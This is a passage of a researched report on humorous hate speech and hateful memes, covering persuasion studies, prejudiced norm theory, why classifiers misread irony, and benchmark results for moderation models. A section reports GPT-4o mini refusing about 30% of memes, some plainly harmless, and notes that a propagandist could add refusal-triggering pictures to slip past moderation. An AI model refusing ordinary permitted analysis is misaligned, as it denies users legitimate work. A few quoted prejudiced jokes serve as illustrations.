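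One explanation for these small averages is that humor provokes two opposing reactions. Nabi, Moyer-Gusé and Byrne (2007) gave 212 undergraduates one of four monologues by the political comedian Bill Maher. Students who found their monologue funnier tended to like Maher more, follow the message more closely and argue against it less in their minds. But they also tended to discount the message, meaning that they decided a joke should not influence their opinion. This discounting limits how much the humor persuades them.

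In a second study, 204 undergraduates read a message based on Chris Rock's comedy. The versions varied in how funny they were, and only some named Rock as the source. Students discounted the humorous versions more than the serious ones and, immediately after reading, found them no more persuasive. A week later, however, the humorous message had become more persuasive.

Psychologists call a delayed gain like this a sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that someone receives a message together with a reason to disregard it, and over time stops associating the two. A reader of the Eastbank joke might remember weeks later the claim that Eastbankers steal bicycles, but forget that it came from a joke. If that happened regularly, propagandists would benefit from jokes that persuaded nobody at first, and experiments that measured attitudes only once would miss the harm.

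Walter and colleagues looked for a sleeper effect of humor in the research they pooled and did not find support for one. A single experiment with students does not outweigh that result. The effect remains possible, particularly for people who see the same claim in dozens of different memes, but assuming that every joke people shrug off will influence them later would be a mistake.

Satire may do more harm to a person's reputation than direct criticism does. Kellogg Insight's *Does Satire Soften the Blow of Criticism?* (2025) describes a series of experiments by Hooria Jazaieri and Derek Rucker. In the first, more than 1,300 people watched a video about one of twenty well-known men. Half saw a parody and half saw direct criticism. They judged the two kinds of video equally critical, but the parodies left the men with lower reputation scores. The difference was slight, according to The Psychologist,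 and the videos differed in more than their humor. For example, the parody of the quarterback Tom Brady was a *Saturday Night Live* sketch, while the direct criticism was a press conference.

A second experiment came closer to isolating the effect of the joke. Nearly 300 people saw a photograph of José Mourinho, a soccer manager known for losing his jobs, with no headline, a critical headline or a satirical one about the same problem. The satirical headline produced the lowest ratings of him, and Jazaieri and Rucker got the same result with a fictitious person. In another experiment, people who saw the satirical headline were less inclined to credit Mourinho with intentions, complex thought and emotions. The researchers conclude that satire dehumanizes its targets. But when people watched a satirical clip of a business executive and then imagined a pleasant conversation with him, the satire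 did no more harm than direct criticism. An effect so easily cancelled may not last long. Many legitimate satirists also hope for this effect, since they mock powerful people to lower their standing.

Few experimenters separate humor from the message it carries. Miczo and Zhao, in *The Effects of Humor in the Media*, reviewed 47 articles and found that most compared one piece of humorous content with one piece without humor. If people who watch a comedian mock immigrants then like immigrants less than people who watched a weather forecast, the cause could equally be the humor or what the comedian said about immigrants.

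A better test would show one group the Eastbank joke and another group a serious sentence making the same accusation, from the same source. It would measure opinions of Eastbankers beforehand, immediately afterwards and a few weeks later. Neither the pooled studies nor the Mourinho headlines provide such a test for extremist propaganda, so they can't show how much of a hateful meme's effect, if any, comes from the humor.

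### Tolerance of prejudice

A joke could do harm without changing anyone's opinion of its target. Ford and Ferguson (2004), in *Social Consequences of Disparagement Humor*, introduced "prejudiced norm theory" to explain how disparagement humor makes people more tolerant of discrimination. Ford's premise, as he described it in an article for The Conversation, is that prejudiced people usually hide their views for fear of criticism and express them when something around them signals that it is safe.

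According to the theory, a joke provides that signal in four steps. First, the person telling it invites listeners to drop their usual critical attitude and treat its subject lightly. Listeners who accept tacitly agree that, in this company, it is fine to make light of discrimination. People who already hold the prejudice are the most likely to accept. They then take this agreement as a rule for their own behavior, and say or tolerate things they would normally suppress. The resident who dislikes Eastbankers learns that his neighbors will put up with his opinion, even though the joke gives him no new information about Eastbankers.

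The theory mainly concerns groups towards which society's attitudes are divided, so that prejudiced people feel some pressure to keep quiet. *Sexist jokes don’t appear to increase rape proclivity among men* (McLatchie and Thomae, 2023) cites experiments in which disparaging jokes made prejudice against Muslims and gay men more acceptable, but had no such effect for terrorists or for politicians, whom people already feel free to dislike. If these findings hold up, they are a reason to make safeguards more lenient towards jokes about ministers than jokes about minorities.

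For *Sexist Humor and Beliefs that Justify Societal Sexism* (2013), Ford, Woodzicka and colleagues recruited 80 American men online and measured their hostile sexism, or antagonism towards women. Each man then imagined watching the staff of a local newspaper chat. The staff told sexist jokes in one version, made serious remarks with the same sexist message in another, and told harmless jokes in the third. The men then rated statements such as "In general, relations between men and women are fair" as though they were still with the staff.

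After sexist jokes, men with more hostile attitudes were much more likely to accept the existing position of women. The standardized slope between hostility and acceptance, which would be 0 if they were unrelated, was 0.66 after the sexist jokes, −0.01 after the serious remarks and 0.08 after the harmless jokes. The serious remarks conveyed the same message as the sexist jokes, so they should also have brought out sexist beliefs if the content alone did so. The experiment therefore comes unusually close to isolating the effect of humor.

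The result is fragile, though. The study split 80 men into three groups, with only about 27 in each. Ford and colleagues did not measure whether participants thought the newspaper's staff tolerated sexism, which is the theory's central claim. They also report slopes but not how high the most sexist men scored in each group. A slope could be steep partly because the least sexist men found the jokes offensive and became more critical of women's position. The serious remarks also came with a note that they reflected the speakers' real beliefs, so humor was not the only difference between the groups.

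Earlier experiments that Ford and colleagues cite fill part of this gap. In one, men high in hostile sexism imagined having made sexist remarks to a new employee, and felt less bad if they had first read sexist jokes. Their impression that other people tolerated the remarks accounted for the effect. In another, sexist jokes did less to increase tolerance of a sexist event when participants were told to interpret the jokes as they would a serious message. The theory predicts this, since these participants kept their critical attitude.

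In 2013, Thomae and Viki extended the theory, reporting that sexist jokes made men high in hostile sexism more willing to say they would behave like the man in a series of date-rape scenarios. Thomae, the study's first author, and McLatchie later repeated it twice but failed to replicate the result. They registered their plans in advance and analyzed data from 530 men, compared with 107 participants in the original. One group read four sexist jokes and one non-sexist joke, while the control group read four non-sexist jokes and one sexist joke.

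Neither attempt reproduced the effect. In both, the jokes' estimated effect on the more sexist men was slightly in the opposite direction. When McLatchie and Thomae combined all three studies, the data were about 25 times more likely if the jokes had no such effect than if they had one.

The replications also have weaknesses. They had no attention checks, and some participants wrote irrelevant text when asked for a joke, although excluding those participants hardly changed the conclusions. Participants also rated the control jokes as far more sexist than people had in the original study, which reduced the contrast between the groups. McLatchie and Thomae do not claim to have refuted prejudiced norm theory, and they did not repeat any of Ford's own experiments. But their results cast doubt on one of the most alarming findings supporting the theory, and are a good reason to be cautious about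 other small studies with similar designs, including the one with 80 men.

*Scrutinizing sexism in comedy under the lens of social identity threat* (Weber, Klingelhoefer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2008 experiment in which sexist humor made men high in hostile sexism less willing to donate to a women's organization. In the paper's own experiment, also preregistered, 384 people watched just over a minute of the comedian Anthony Jeselnik. One clip included a rape joke about his girlfriend, and the other made fun of babies on airplanes. Participants found the two clips about equally funny and equally inappropriate.

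The sexist clip did not increase benevolent sexism, the patronizing belief that women are delicate and need protection. Weber and colleagues do not consider this strong evidence for or against prejudiced norm theory, because the jokes were so hostile that it might have been better to measure hostile sexism. There was some sign that the clip harmed women. After watching it, women were less interested than men in taking a leadership role, while the sexes did not differ after the other clip. But the difference between women who saw the sexist clip and women who saw the other one narrowly missed statistical significance.

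### Belief in satire as fact

Someone who takes a joke literally has no reason to discount it, so a satirical story that fools its readers works like any other false report. LaMarre and colleagues' experiment with *The Colbert Report* is only indirect evidence of this, because students who took Stephen Colbert at his word misjudged his opinions, and a viewer can do that without accepting any false factual claim.

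In *Too Many People Think Satirical News Is Real* (2019), Garrett, Bond and Poulsen repeatedly surveyed Americans about false political claims that were circulating widely on social media, including some from the satirical websites The Babylon Bee and The Onion. Substantial minorities believed some of these claims. Republicans were more likely to believe stories from the Bee, which has a conservative outlook, and Democrats to believe stories from The Onion.

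The surveys asked about the claims without the jokes, layout or website name that could have warned respondents they were satire. Similar cues are lost when people share a screenshot or summary without its source. But some respondents may never have come across the story and only guessed that a politician they disliked had said something foolish. The surveys are therefore better evidence that people believe claims that began as satire than that reading satire convinced them.

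This kind of error can happen even with a harmless spoof. A safeguard that removed every satirical claim somebody might believe would remove much ordinary satire, because Poe's law applies to headlines as well as forum posts. The risk is greater when a propagandist invents a quotation, lets it circulate as fact and calls it satire only after somebody objects.

### How AI persuasion compares

Experiments with AI suggest how far a short text can move opinion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had British adults either read a 200-word persuasive message by a language model or discuss a political issue with one. The conversation moved opinion more than the message did, by 2.94 percentage points (41%) with GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52%) with GPT-4.5. These figures imply that the messages moved opinion by about 7 points and the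 conversations by about 10. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained. Models tended to persuade more when they supplied more factual claims, and a meme has little room for those. The experiments did not compare jokes with serious arguments, so they can't show how persuasive a meme would have been.

Changes of opinion are also a poor guide to what people will do. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), conversations with AI increased the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points in one of two studies. The approaches that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on behavior was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. If ironic propaganda works in the same way, it could mobilize sympathizers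 without converting anyone, and an experiment that measured only attitudes would miss this. However, participants were paid to talk to the model and did so for about seven minutes on average, whereas someone scrolling through a feed may look at a meme for only a few seconds.

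## Why do automated classifiers misread jokes?

A classifier may misjudge a joke because it has learned a poor rule, for instance that a slur always means hate. Better training can often fix that. But sometimes the post itself doesn't contain enough information to judge it, as when a bigot and a critic of bigotry share exactly the same meme, and more training on such posts won't help. The people who label the training examples also disagree about which jokes are offensive, so it isn't always clear what the classifier should learn.

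### How a text classifier learns

Developers start with thousands of posts that people have labeled as hateful or harmless. The simplest kind of program gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a post, and flags the post if the total passes a threshold. During training, the program compares its results with the labels, slightly lowering the weights of words in harmless posts it scored too high and raising the weights of words in hateful posts it scored too low. After many rounds, the words that occur mostly in hateful posts have the highest weights.

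Suppose a slur occurs in 1,000 training posts, and people labeled 900 of them hateful. A classifier can get 90% of these posts right by giving the slur a high weight. To get the other 100 right, it would have to learn to recognize quotation and sarcasm from far fewer examples. More advanced classifiers, such as those built on the 2018 language model BERT, represent each word in a way that depends on the words around it, so they can in principle distinguish "I hate them" from "He says he hates them". But training rewards only agreement with the labels, so a classifier tends to keep a shortcut that works on most of the posts.

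The way researchers collect posts strengthens this shortcut. Hate speech makes up only about 1% of online speech, according to an estimate cited in *HateModerate* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024), so researchers often search for posts that contain offensive words. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) compared the resulting datasets and found that 70% of the hateful posts in one and 74% in another contained expletives. A classifier trained on such data is given few examples of politely worded hate.

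### Hate without slurs

The Eastbank joke contains no offensive word. ElSherief and colleagues call this kind of hate implicit, and they built a dataset to study it. They gathered 4.7 million tweets posted by prominent American hate groups from 2015 to 2017, filtered out the overtly offensive ones, and paid people to label a sample. Trained research assistants then sorted the implicitly hateful tweets into six main categories, including irony.

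The irony category covers sarcasm, humor and satire that attack or demean a protected group or individual. The researchers' example is "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans." A hate group that says this is mocking Disney for supposedly employing only non-citizens, by which the group means non-whites. A union organizer could use the same words to complain about outsourcing.

At first, only 134 of the 4,153 categorized tweets were ironic. To find more, the researchers used a classifier to pick likely ones from unlabeled tweets, added posts from two other datasets, and had the assistants label them all. This brought the irony category to 797 of 6,346 posts.

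The best classifier that ElSherief and colleagues tested achieved an F1 of 0.70 at separating implicit hate from harmless posts. Perspective, a Google tool that many platforms have used to rate comments, scored 0.55. The best classifier mistook only 9% of the ironic posts for harmless ones, compared with 36% of those inciting violence and 30% of those expressing white grievance. The low figure for irony may make it look easier to detect than it is, because the three categories with the lowest miss rates were the ones the researchers had enlarged with examples that a classifier helped to find. They warn that such examples may be easier than average. In a sample of 100 hateful posts that the best classifier missed, 15 depended on irony.

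Classifiers also miss content that is mildly worded. Zheng and colleagues tested detectors against each of Facebook's 41 rules on hate speech and found that the detectors enforced severe rules, such as those against violent speech, better than milder ones, such as those against stereotyping. Disparagement humor often consists of a stereotype and a punchline, so this weakness makes it harder to detect.

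### Slurs without hate

The same reliance on surface words produces false alarms. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote 3,728 short test cases, many of which pair a hateful sentence with a similarly worded harmless one. When they tested Perspective in December 2020, it correctly flagged 98.6% of sentences that called a group scum or used similarly dehumanizing language. But it also flagged 84% of sentences that quoted hate to denounce it, and 96% of sentences such as "No Muslim deserves to die."

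Perspective did no better with slurs that members of a group have reclaimed and use among themselves. It flagged 72% of these harmless uses and only 66% of hateful uses. The two sets contained different mixes of slurs, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the tool clearly wasn't telling the uses apart. Not every tool over-flagged; a rival product called SiftNinja missed 91% of the hateful sentences.

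Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Someone who writes "Jews are born greedy" uses the phrase to make a claim, while someone who writes "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes" mentions it to reject the claim. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested language models on real pairs like this. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech. Across replies to hate speech and misinformation, it wrongly flagged 16% of those in which it had mistaken mention for use, and 5% of the rest. This suggests that confusing the two causes false alarms, though some replies may have been harder to classify on both tasks.

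Irony makes the distinction even harder, because an ironist who echoes someone else's thought doesn't mark it as a quotation. When a critic posts the Eastbank joke to mock the town's bigots, a classifier has no quotation marks or verb such as "claims" to identify the thought as someone else's.

An "anti-joke" sets up a prejudiced punchline and then withholds it, as in "Why do black people eat fried chicken? Because it tastes good." This example comes from HaHackathon, a competition for programs that detect and rate humor, which Meaney, Wilson and colleagues organized and described in *SemEval-2021 Task 7* (2021). The best programs wrongly predicted that people would find many such jokes highly offensive, apparently because the programs relied too much on the setup. The organizers had tried to prevent this by including 1,000 jokes that made fun of a commonly targeted group and 1,000 that mentioned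 such a group without making fun of it.

Instructions and training can reduce these errors. Gligorić and colleagues lowered error rates by explaining in the prompt the difference between use and mention, and Zheng and colleagues improved a popular detector by training it on examples written for specific rules. But progress has been uneven. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), the language model Llama-3 misclassified 94% of one type of sentence that condemns hate. Models from 2026 do much better on HateCheck, although one of the four tested in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) still flagged 27 of 173 posts that quoted hate to oppose it.

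### How a meme classifier combines picture and text

A meme classifier has to combine a picture with its caption. An image encoder converts the picture into a list of numbers that represent its contents, and a text encoder does the same for the caption. The classifier can then score the picture and caption separately and average the scores, which engineers call late fusion. It can instead join the two lists of numbers and pass them to another network. Or it can process words and regions of the picture together from an early stage, so that the meaning of "this" in a caption can depend on what the picture shows.

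*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) describes a test that researchers at Facebook AI designed to be impossible to pass by looking at only the picture or only the caption. It gives the example of the caption "love the way you smell today" on a photograph of a skunk. Each is harmless alone, but together they make an insult.

For each hateful meme, annotators looked for benign confounders, which are harmless near-copies made by changing only the image or only the text. In the illustration, replacing the skunk with roses turns the insult into a compliment. Changing only the caption, to "skunks have a very particular smell", turns it into a statement of fact. A program that ignores the picture must label the skunk meme and the rose meme the same way, so it gets one wrong. A program that ignores the caption has the same problem with the two skunk memes.

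The final dataset contained 10,000 memes, which annotators rebuilt from real ones using licensed stock photographs, spending an average of 27 minutes on each. Half the memes in the test set were hateful, so guessing would be about 50% accurate.

| What judged the memes in 2020 | Accuracy on the test set |
|---|---|
| Picture only (the weaker of two versions is 0.4 points lower) | 52.7% |
| Caption only | 62.8% |
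| Average of a picture score and a caption score | 63.2% |
| Joined lists of numbers | 61.5% |
| Words and image regions processed together (best model) | 69.5% |
| Trained people | 84.7% |

The best model was about 15 points behind people, who themselves disagreed with the official label on more than one meme in seven. Adding the picture barely helped unless the model processed it together with the words.

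The challenge may have had shortcuts of its own. *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020) observes that annotators made most of the hateful memes harmless by replacing the caption with a description of the picture. A program might therefore learn that descriptive captions are harmless without understanding any insults. According to *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020), the organizers of the competition that followed added confounders that VisualBERT, one of the leading models, had misclassified. These made the test harder, especially for similar programs.

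The challenge also barely tests the ability to recognize satire. Its confounders are mostly compliments and plain descriptions, so a program could do well without having to distinguish a hateful meme from a parody of one.

### Why adding two scores is not enough

Adding a score for the caption to a score for the picture can fail however good the two scores are. Take two captions about the people of Eastbank and two pictures:

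| | Picture of a skunk | Picture of roses |
|---|---|---|
| "Eastbankers smell like this" | Hateful | Harmless |
| "Eastbankers smell nothing like this" | Harmless | Hateful |

Let *a* be the score for the first caption and *b* the score for the second. Let *s* be the score for the skunk and *r* the score for the roses. The program flags a meme if the sum of its two scores is greater than a threshold *t*. To get all four memes right, it has to satisfy four inequalities:

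- *a* + *s* > *t* (flag the first caption with the skunk)
- *b* + *r* > *t* (flag the second caption with the roses)
- *a* + *r* ≤ *t* (allow the first caption with the roses)
- *b* + *s* ≤ *t* (allow the second caption with the skunk)

Adding the first two gives *a* + *b* + *s* + *r* > 2*t*, and adding the last two gives *a* + *b* + *s* + *r* ≤ 2*t*. Both can't be true, so no choice of scores and threshold works. Averaging the scores or weighting them unequally doesn't help, because the result is still a sum of one number for the caption and one for the picture.

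Multiplying the scores does separate the hateful memes from the harmless ones. If the first caption and the skunk each score 1, and the second caption and the roses each score −1, the product is 1 for both hateful memes and −1 for both harmless ones. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) describes a classifier that works similarly on a larger scale, multiplying the numbers that represent the picture by those that represent the text. This strengthens the signal where they agree and produces negative values where they conflict, as when a caption about "respect" accompanies a picture of an execution.

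The proof fits the poor result for averaging in 2020 but does not fully explain it, because a hateful meme and its two benign confounders fill only three of the four cells in the table, and a sum can get any three right. A classifier can also fail even if it is able to represent the right rule. The network that Kiela and colleagues tested received both lists of numbers and could in principle have learned the pattern in the table, but it did slightly worse than the caption-only classifier.

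### Identical memes with different meanings

Better image recognition can't solve every case. Suppose 100 people post the same Eastbank meme, with the same picture and caption. Of these, 60 mean it and 40 post it to show how ugly the prejudice is. The platform wants to remove the 60 sincere posts and keep the other 40.

A classifier that receives only the meme gets the same input 100 times. If it flags every copy, it is right 60 times and raises 40 false alarms. If it allows every copy, it is right 40 times and misses 60 hateful posts. Flagging copies at random does no better on average than flagging them all, because it only mixes these two results. No classifier, however capable, can therefore expect to get more than 60% right from the meme alone.

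The limit applies only to these copies, and only if the right answer depends on why someone posted the meme. A platform could avoid the limit by banning the meme outright. The classifier could then enforce the rule perfectly, but the 40 critics would still lose their posts.

To do better without such a ban, the classifier needs information from outside the meme:

| Context | How it could help | What it could cost |
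|---|---|---|
| Account | Months of similar posts suggest that the author is serious. | The platform has to analyze a person's political views, and may mistake a satirist who stays in character for a bigot. |
| Thread | The author may have written "Look what my uncle sent me." | The platform has to process other people's messages, and a bigot can make up an uncle. |
| Community | A meme probably means something different in a satire group than in a hate group. | Membership can reveal a person's religion or sexuality, and critics who join a hate group to monitor it look like supporters. |
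| Date | A joke may refer to that week's news, or use a symbol that later became hateful. | Privacy costs little here, but the classifier needs current knowledge and may judge old posts by new meanings. |

Context reduces a classifier's errors but doesn't eliminate them. Suppose 50 of the 100 copies come from accounts that often attack Eastbankers, and 45 of those are serious. Of the 50 copies from other accounts, 15 are serious. A classifier that flags only the first group is right 80 times, compared with 60 if it flags every copy. False alarms fall from 40 to 5, but the classifier misses 15 hateful posts. The five critics lose their posts because of what else they have written, which they may reasonably consider unfair.

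The privacy problem is clearest with reclaimed slurs, whose meaning can depend on whether the speaker belongs to the group. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language models and moderation systems, most of them several years old, on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. None agreed reliably with annotators from the communities concerned. Giving the models definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed their explanations more than their decisions. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions can't replace contextual judgment. But if the missing context is the author's race or sexual orientation, a platform would have to collect or guess that highly sensitive information.

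### When the labelers disagree

A classifier learns to reproduce its training labels. The students in Schmid's experiment failed to recognize about a third of the humorous hateful memes as hostile. A classifier trained on their answers would have learned to let similar memes through.

Researchers sometimes avoid the difficulty by leaving jokes out. Röttger and colleagues excluded humor from HateCheck because they wanted only sentences with a clear correct answer. One campaigner they interviewed said that whether a joke is hateful is "a value judgment thing".

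HaHackathon measured how much people disagree about humor and offense. Its organizers collected 10,000 short texts, mostly tweets, and had 20 Americans aged 18 to 70 judge each one. Raters said whether the text was intended to be funny and whether it was generally offensive. If they answered yes to either question, they rated how funny or offensive it was from 1 to 5. The organizers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Raters mostly agreed on whether a text was meant as humor (0.74), agreed less on how offensive it was (0.52) and barely agreed on how funny it was (0.12).

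The programs in the competition had to predict the average offense rating, with "not offensive" counting as 0. An average can hide sharp disagreement. If ten people rate a joke 4 and ten find nothing wrong with it, the average is 2, the same as if all twenty had found it mildly offensive.

Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2022) later analyzed the same ratings in *Don't Take it Personally* and found that women and older people tended to give higher offense ratings. A joke about blinding children averaged 2.2 among women and 0.17 among men, while a pun about a Jewish pirate's dead wife averaged 1.0 among women and 2.1 among men. These are among the widest gaps, and the overall difference between the sexes was much smaller. Still, who labels the jokes can affect which ones a classifier treats as offensive.

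More training and clearer definitions can improve agreement among annotators, up to a point. ElSherief and colleagues found that online workers agreed less than 30% of the time when sorting implicit hate into categories, so they trained three research assistants over several sessions. The assistants still reached only moderate agreement.

Another approach is to predict which jokes people will disagree about and send those to human reviewers. HaHackathon included a version of this prediction task, in which programs had to identify jokes whose funniness ratings varied unusually widely. The best program scored an F1 of 0.630. Several others scored 0.624, the same score a program would get by calling every joke controversial.

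## How well do current models recognize hateful memes and satire?

On the Hateful Memes Challenge, the test built around benign confounders, the best models are now within three percentage points of trained people. But they reach that level only after training on thousands of memes from the same collection, and their performance can fall to chance level on memes from other collections. In a test on Arabic memes, leading general-purpose models without such training rarely flagged harmless humor but missed more than half of the hateful memes. Some models can explain satirical news almost perfectly, but that is a different skill from deciding whether a joke is hateful.

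### Results on the Hateful Memes Challenge

The strongest systems start from a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. Developers can ask such a model whether a meme is hateful, or they can first fine-tune it by training it further on labeled examples.

In *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection*, Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, in two stages. The model first learned to label memes. An added component then learned to group similar memes with the same label and separate similar memes with opposite labels, which matters when a collection contains many harmless near-copies of hateful memes. Accuracy was 63.2% without fine-tuning, 78.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and 82.1% with the two-stage method, which had an AUROC of 0.91.

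In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) reached almost the same accuracy with a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B. They first trained it on labels, explanations and step-by-step reasoning written by GPT-4.1. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produced 16 answers for each meme and was rewarded for those with the right label, the required format, enough reasoning and an explanation close to a reference text.

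| System | Fine-tuned on Hateful Memes? | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 65.0% | Mei and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | No | 74.1% | Kmainasi and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with reinforcement learning | Yes | 82.0% | Kmainasi and colleagues |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, two-stage method | Yes | 82.1% | Mei and colleagues |
| Trained people in 2020 | – | 84.7% | Kiela and colleagues |

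Small differences between these rows mean little, because the test sets differ. Kmainasi and colleagues used 2,000 memes, of which 37.5% were hateful, so a program that labeled every meme harmless would have been 62.5% accurate. The same program would have been 50% accurate on the test set that people took in 2020. The human figure measures agreement with the official labels, so a model could exceed it by learning the habits of the people who wrote those labels.

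Accuracy also doesn't show whether a model's errors are missed hateful memes or flagged harmless ones. Kmainasi and colleagues trained their best model further on unlabeled memes, using the answer it gave most often as the label. Accuracy barely changed, from 82.0% to 81.8%, but the model caught fewer of the hateful memes (64.4%, down from 72.9%) and flagged fewer of the harmless ones (7.8%, down from 12.5%). On this test, that means about 64 more misses and 59 fewer false alarms.

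### Memes from other collections

Researchers can check whether a classifier has learned something general by testing it on memes that other people collected. Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *FBHM*, built 5,000 memes for this purpose. They started with 500 memes that illustrate 25 techniques, such as disguised slurs and cheerful captions on cruel pictures. The 500 also include harmless contrasts and replies to hate. The researchers then made ten versions of each meme, changing only the community it refers to.

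Models that had done well on standard datasets dropped to roughly chance level on this test. Without adaptation, models scored about 0.46 to 0.47 in macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless memes. Random guessing would score about 0.49. Adding 32 labeled examples to the prompt raised the score only to between 0.48 and 0.50.

A method that learned small adjustments to a model's internal activity from 500 of the new memes did much better, reaching 0.72 to 0.75. The model's other parameters stayed fixed, so it probably already had much of the knowledge it needed. However, the same four researchers made both the training and test memes, so the adjustments may have taught the model their style as well as a better understanding of hate.

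Models have also done poorly when tested on a different collection of memes from the one they were trained on. In *Small Cues, Big Consequences*, Sharma and Patil (2026) trained four classifiers on memes about LGBTQ+ issues and tested them on Hateful Memes, where the best was 61.1% accurate. Mei and colleagues used standard fine-tuning to train an older model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, on Hateful Memes, and it was only 48.5% accurate on HarMeme, a collection of memes about COVID-19.

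Their two-stage method is a partial remedy. The system finds labeled memes that resemble a new one and classifies it by a vote of their labels, with closer matches counting for more. This raised LLaVA's accuracy on HarMeme to 81.9% without retraining. The method suits platforms well because a new joke format can spread within days, and reviewers could label some examples long before engineers retrain a model, although someone still has to recognize those first examples correctly.

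### Small cues and frontier models

A single detail can change a meme's meaning. In one of Sharma and Patil's examples, two boys hold video game controllers above the caption "shoot them." If they held real guns, the harmless joke about gaming would become a call for violence. A classifier that summarizes the whole picture may barely distinguish the two versions.

Sharma and Patil assembled MemeCF, a collection of 9,895 memes labeled for harm, hate or sarcasm, and recorded the detail that would change each label. That detail was in the text in 76% of the memes, in the image in 19% and in both in 5%. They also built a classifier, MemePIVOT, that divides a meme's image into patches and matches words with the patches that fit them, leaving irrelevant words and patches unmatched. It combines these matches with a summary of the whole meme, and can rely more on whichever is more certain.

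On HarMeme, the summary alone gave 84.6% accuracy, and the full system reached 88.0%. The benefit was much smaller on MemeCF's hateful memes, where MemePIVOT scored 71.4%, compared with 71.1% for an older classifier and 70.4% for Gemma 3, a general-purpose model not trained on the task.

MemeCF probably leaves out many of the most difficult jokes. GPT-5.5 produced the labels, three other models checked them, and the researchers discarded answers with a confidence below 90% before reviewing the rest by hand. Some of the remaining labels are still debatable. For example, MemeCF labels a meme harmful for showing the film villain Dr. Evil making air quotes with the caption "we will drink 'responsibly.'" Many people would call that ordinary humor, but a classifier that flagged it would be marked correct.

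Sharma and Patil also tested four models that were among the leaders in image understanding in April 2026. They gave each model 354 memes from HarMeme and a one-sentence definition of harm.

| Model | Trained on HarMeme? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MemePIVOT | Yes | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 69.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 68.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | No | 61.8% |

The ranking is good evidence that a cheap specialized classifier can beat a frontier model at reproducing a particular set of labels, but weaker evidence that frontier models misunderstand memes. The definition covered anything with "the potential to cause harm," and MemePIVOT had many examples of how annotators applied it, which the other models lacked. The researchers also report AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.78 for the general-purpose models, but these aren't comparable with MemePIVOT's 0.93 because the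 general-purpose models could answer only 0 or 1, while MemePIVOT produced graded scores.

### Safety filters that block memes

A model can also fail to judge a meme by refusing to discuss it. Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025), in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, gave about 500 memes from the Hateful Memes dataset to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They asked it to describe the picture, analyze the text, combine the two and then classify the meme. Of the 487 memes that got a usable response, the model refused 144, or about 30%.

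To find out why, they sent the 144 pictures again without the captions and asked the model to analyze each image. It refused 72 of them. The researchers concluded that the picture had triggered half of the original refusals and the text the other half. In their view, separate filters check the picture and the caption and block the meme before the model can consider the two together.

Such filters would reintroduce the weakness that the Hateful Memes Challenge exposed in 2020, because each would process only half of the meme. Some of the refused memes were plainly harmless. The model refused to analyze a common meme format showing Leonardo DiCaprio laughing, even without a caption. It also refused a non-hateful meme captioned "indians evolution after 15august1947," a reference to India's independence.

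The evidence about pictures is better than the evidence about text. Selvanayagam and Kurti never sent the captions alone, so some of the 72 refusals they attribute to text may have come from the combination of text and picture. That would mean the model was considering both, the opposite of what they conclude. The second request also dropped the mention of hate, which may have made the model more willing to answer. Users can't tell from a refusal whether a separate filter stopped the meme or the model had learned to decline.

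Whatever causes the refusals, a platform that uses such a model has to decide how to handle them. If it treats refusals as flags, it will remove harmless memes along with hateful ones. If it lets refused memes through, a propagandist could get past moderation by adding a picture that reliably triggers a refusal. Sending refused memes to human reviewers avoids both problems, but at a refusal rate of 30% the model would save little work. The experiment covers one old, small model, so it can't show whether current models refuse as often.

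Safety filters also distort the research. In *Learn Before You Judge*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) left OpenAI's and other closed models out of their comparison because the filters might block responses to very harmful memes.

### Errors in the models' reasoning

A model can label a meme correctly without understanding it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues (2026) asked four models to classify 500 examples from the Hateful Memes dataset and justify each answer, then read the justifications for the mistakes. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, LLaVA-7B and Qwen2-7B, all small or old by 2026 standards, so their errors are more useful as examples of what can go wrong than as a measure of current performance.

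Models sometimes chose the right label for the wrong reason. GPT-4o mini correctly flagged a racist meme about Black children, but its explanation cited the harmless opening of the caption and left out the hateful part, "is this a shooting range." LLaVA correctly flagged a misogynistic meme because of a phrase that did not appear in it. Both count as successes in an accuracy score, although the same reasoning could easily produce a mistake on another meme.

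Sensitive words caused other errors. LLaVA and Claude 3 Haiku both flagged a harmless meme containing the word "Jewish," and LLaVA described the text as derogatory. Older text classifiers use the same shortcut when they flag slurs in quotations, but these models also gave plausible explanations for their decisions.

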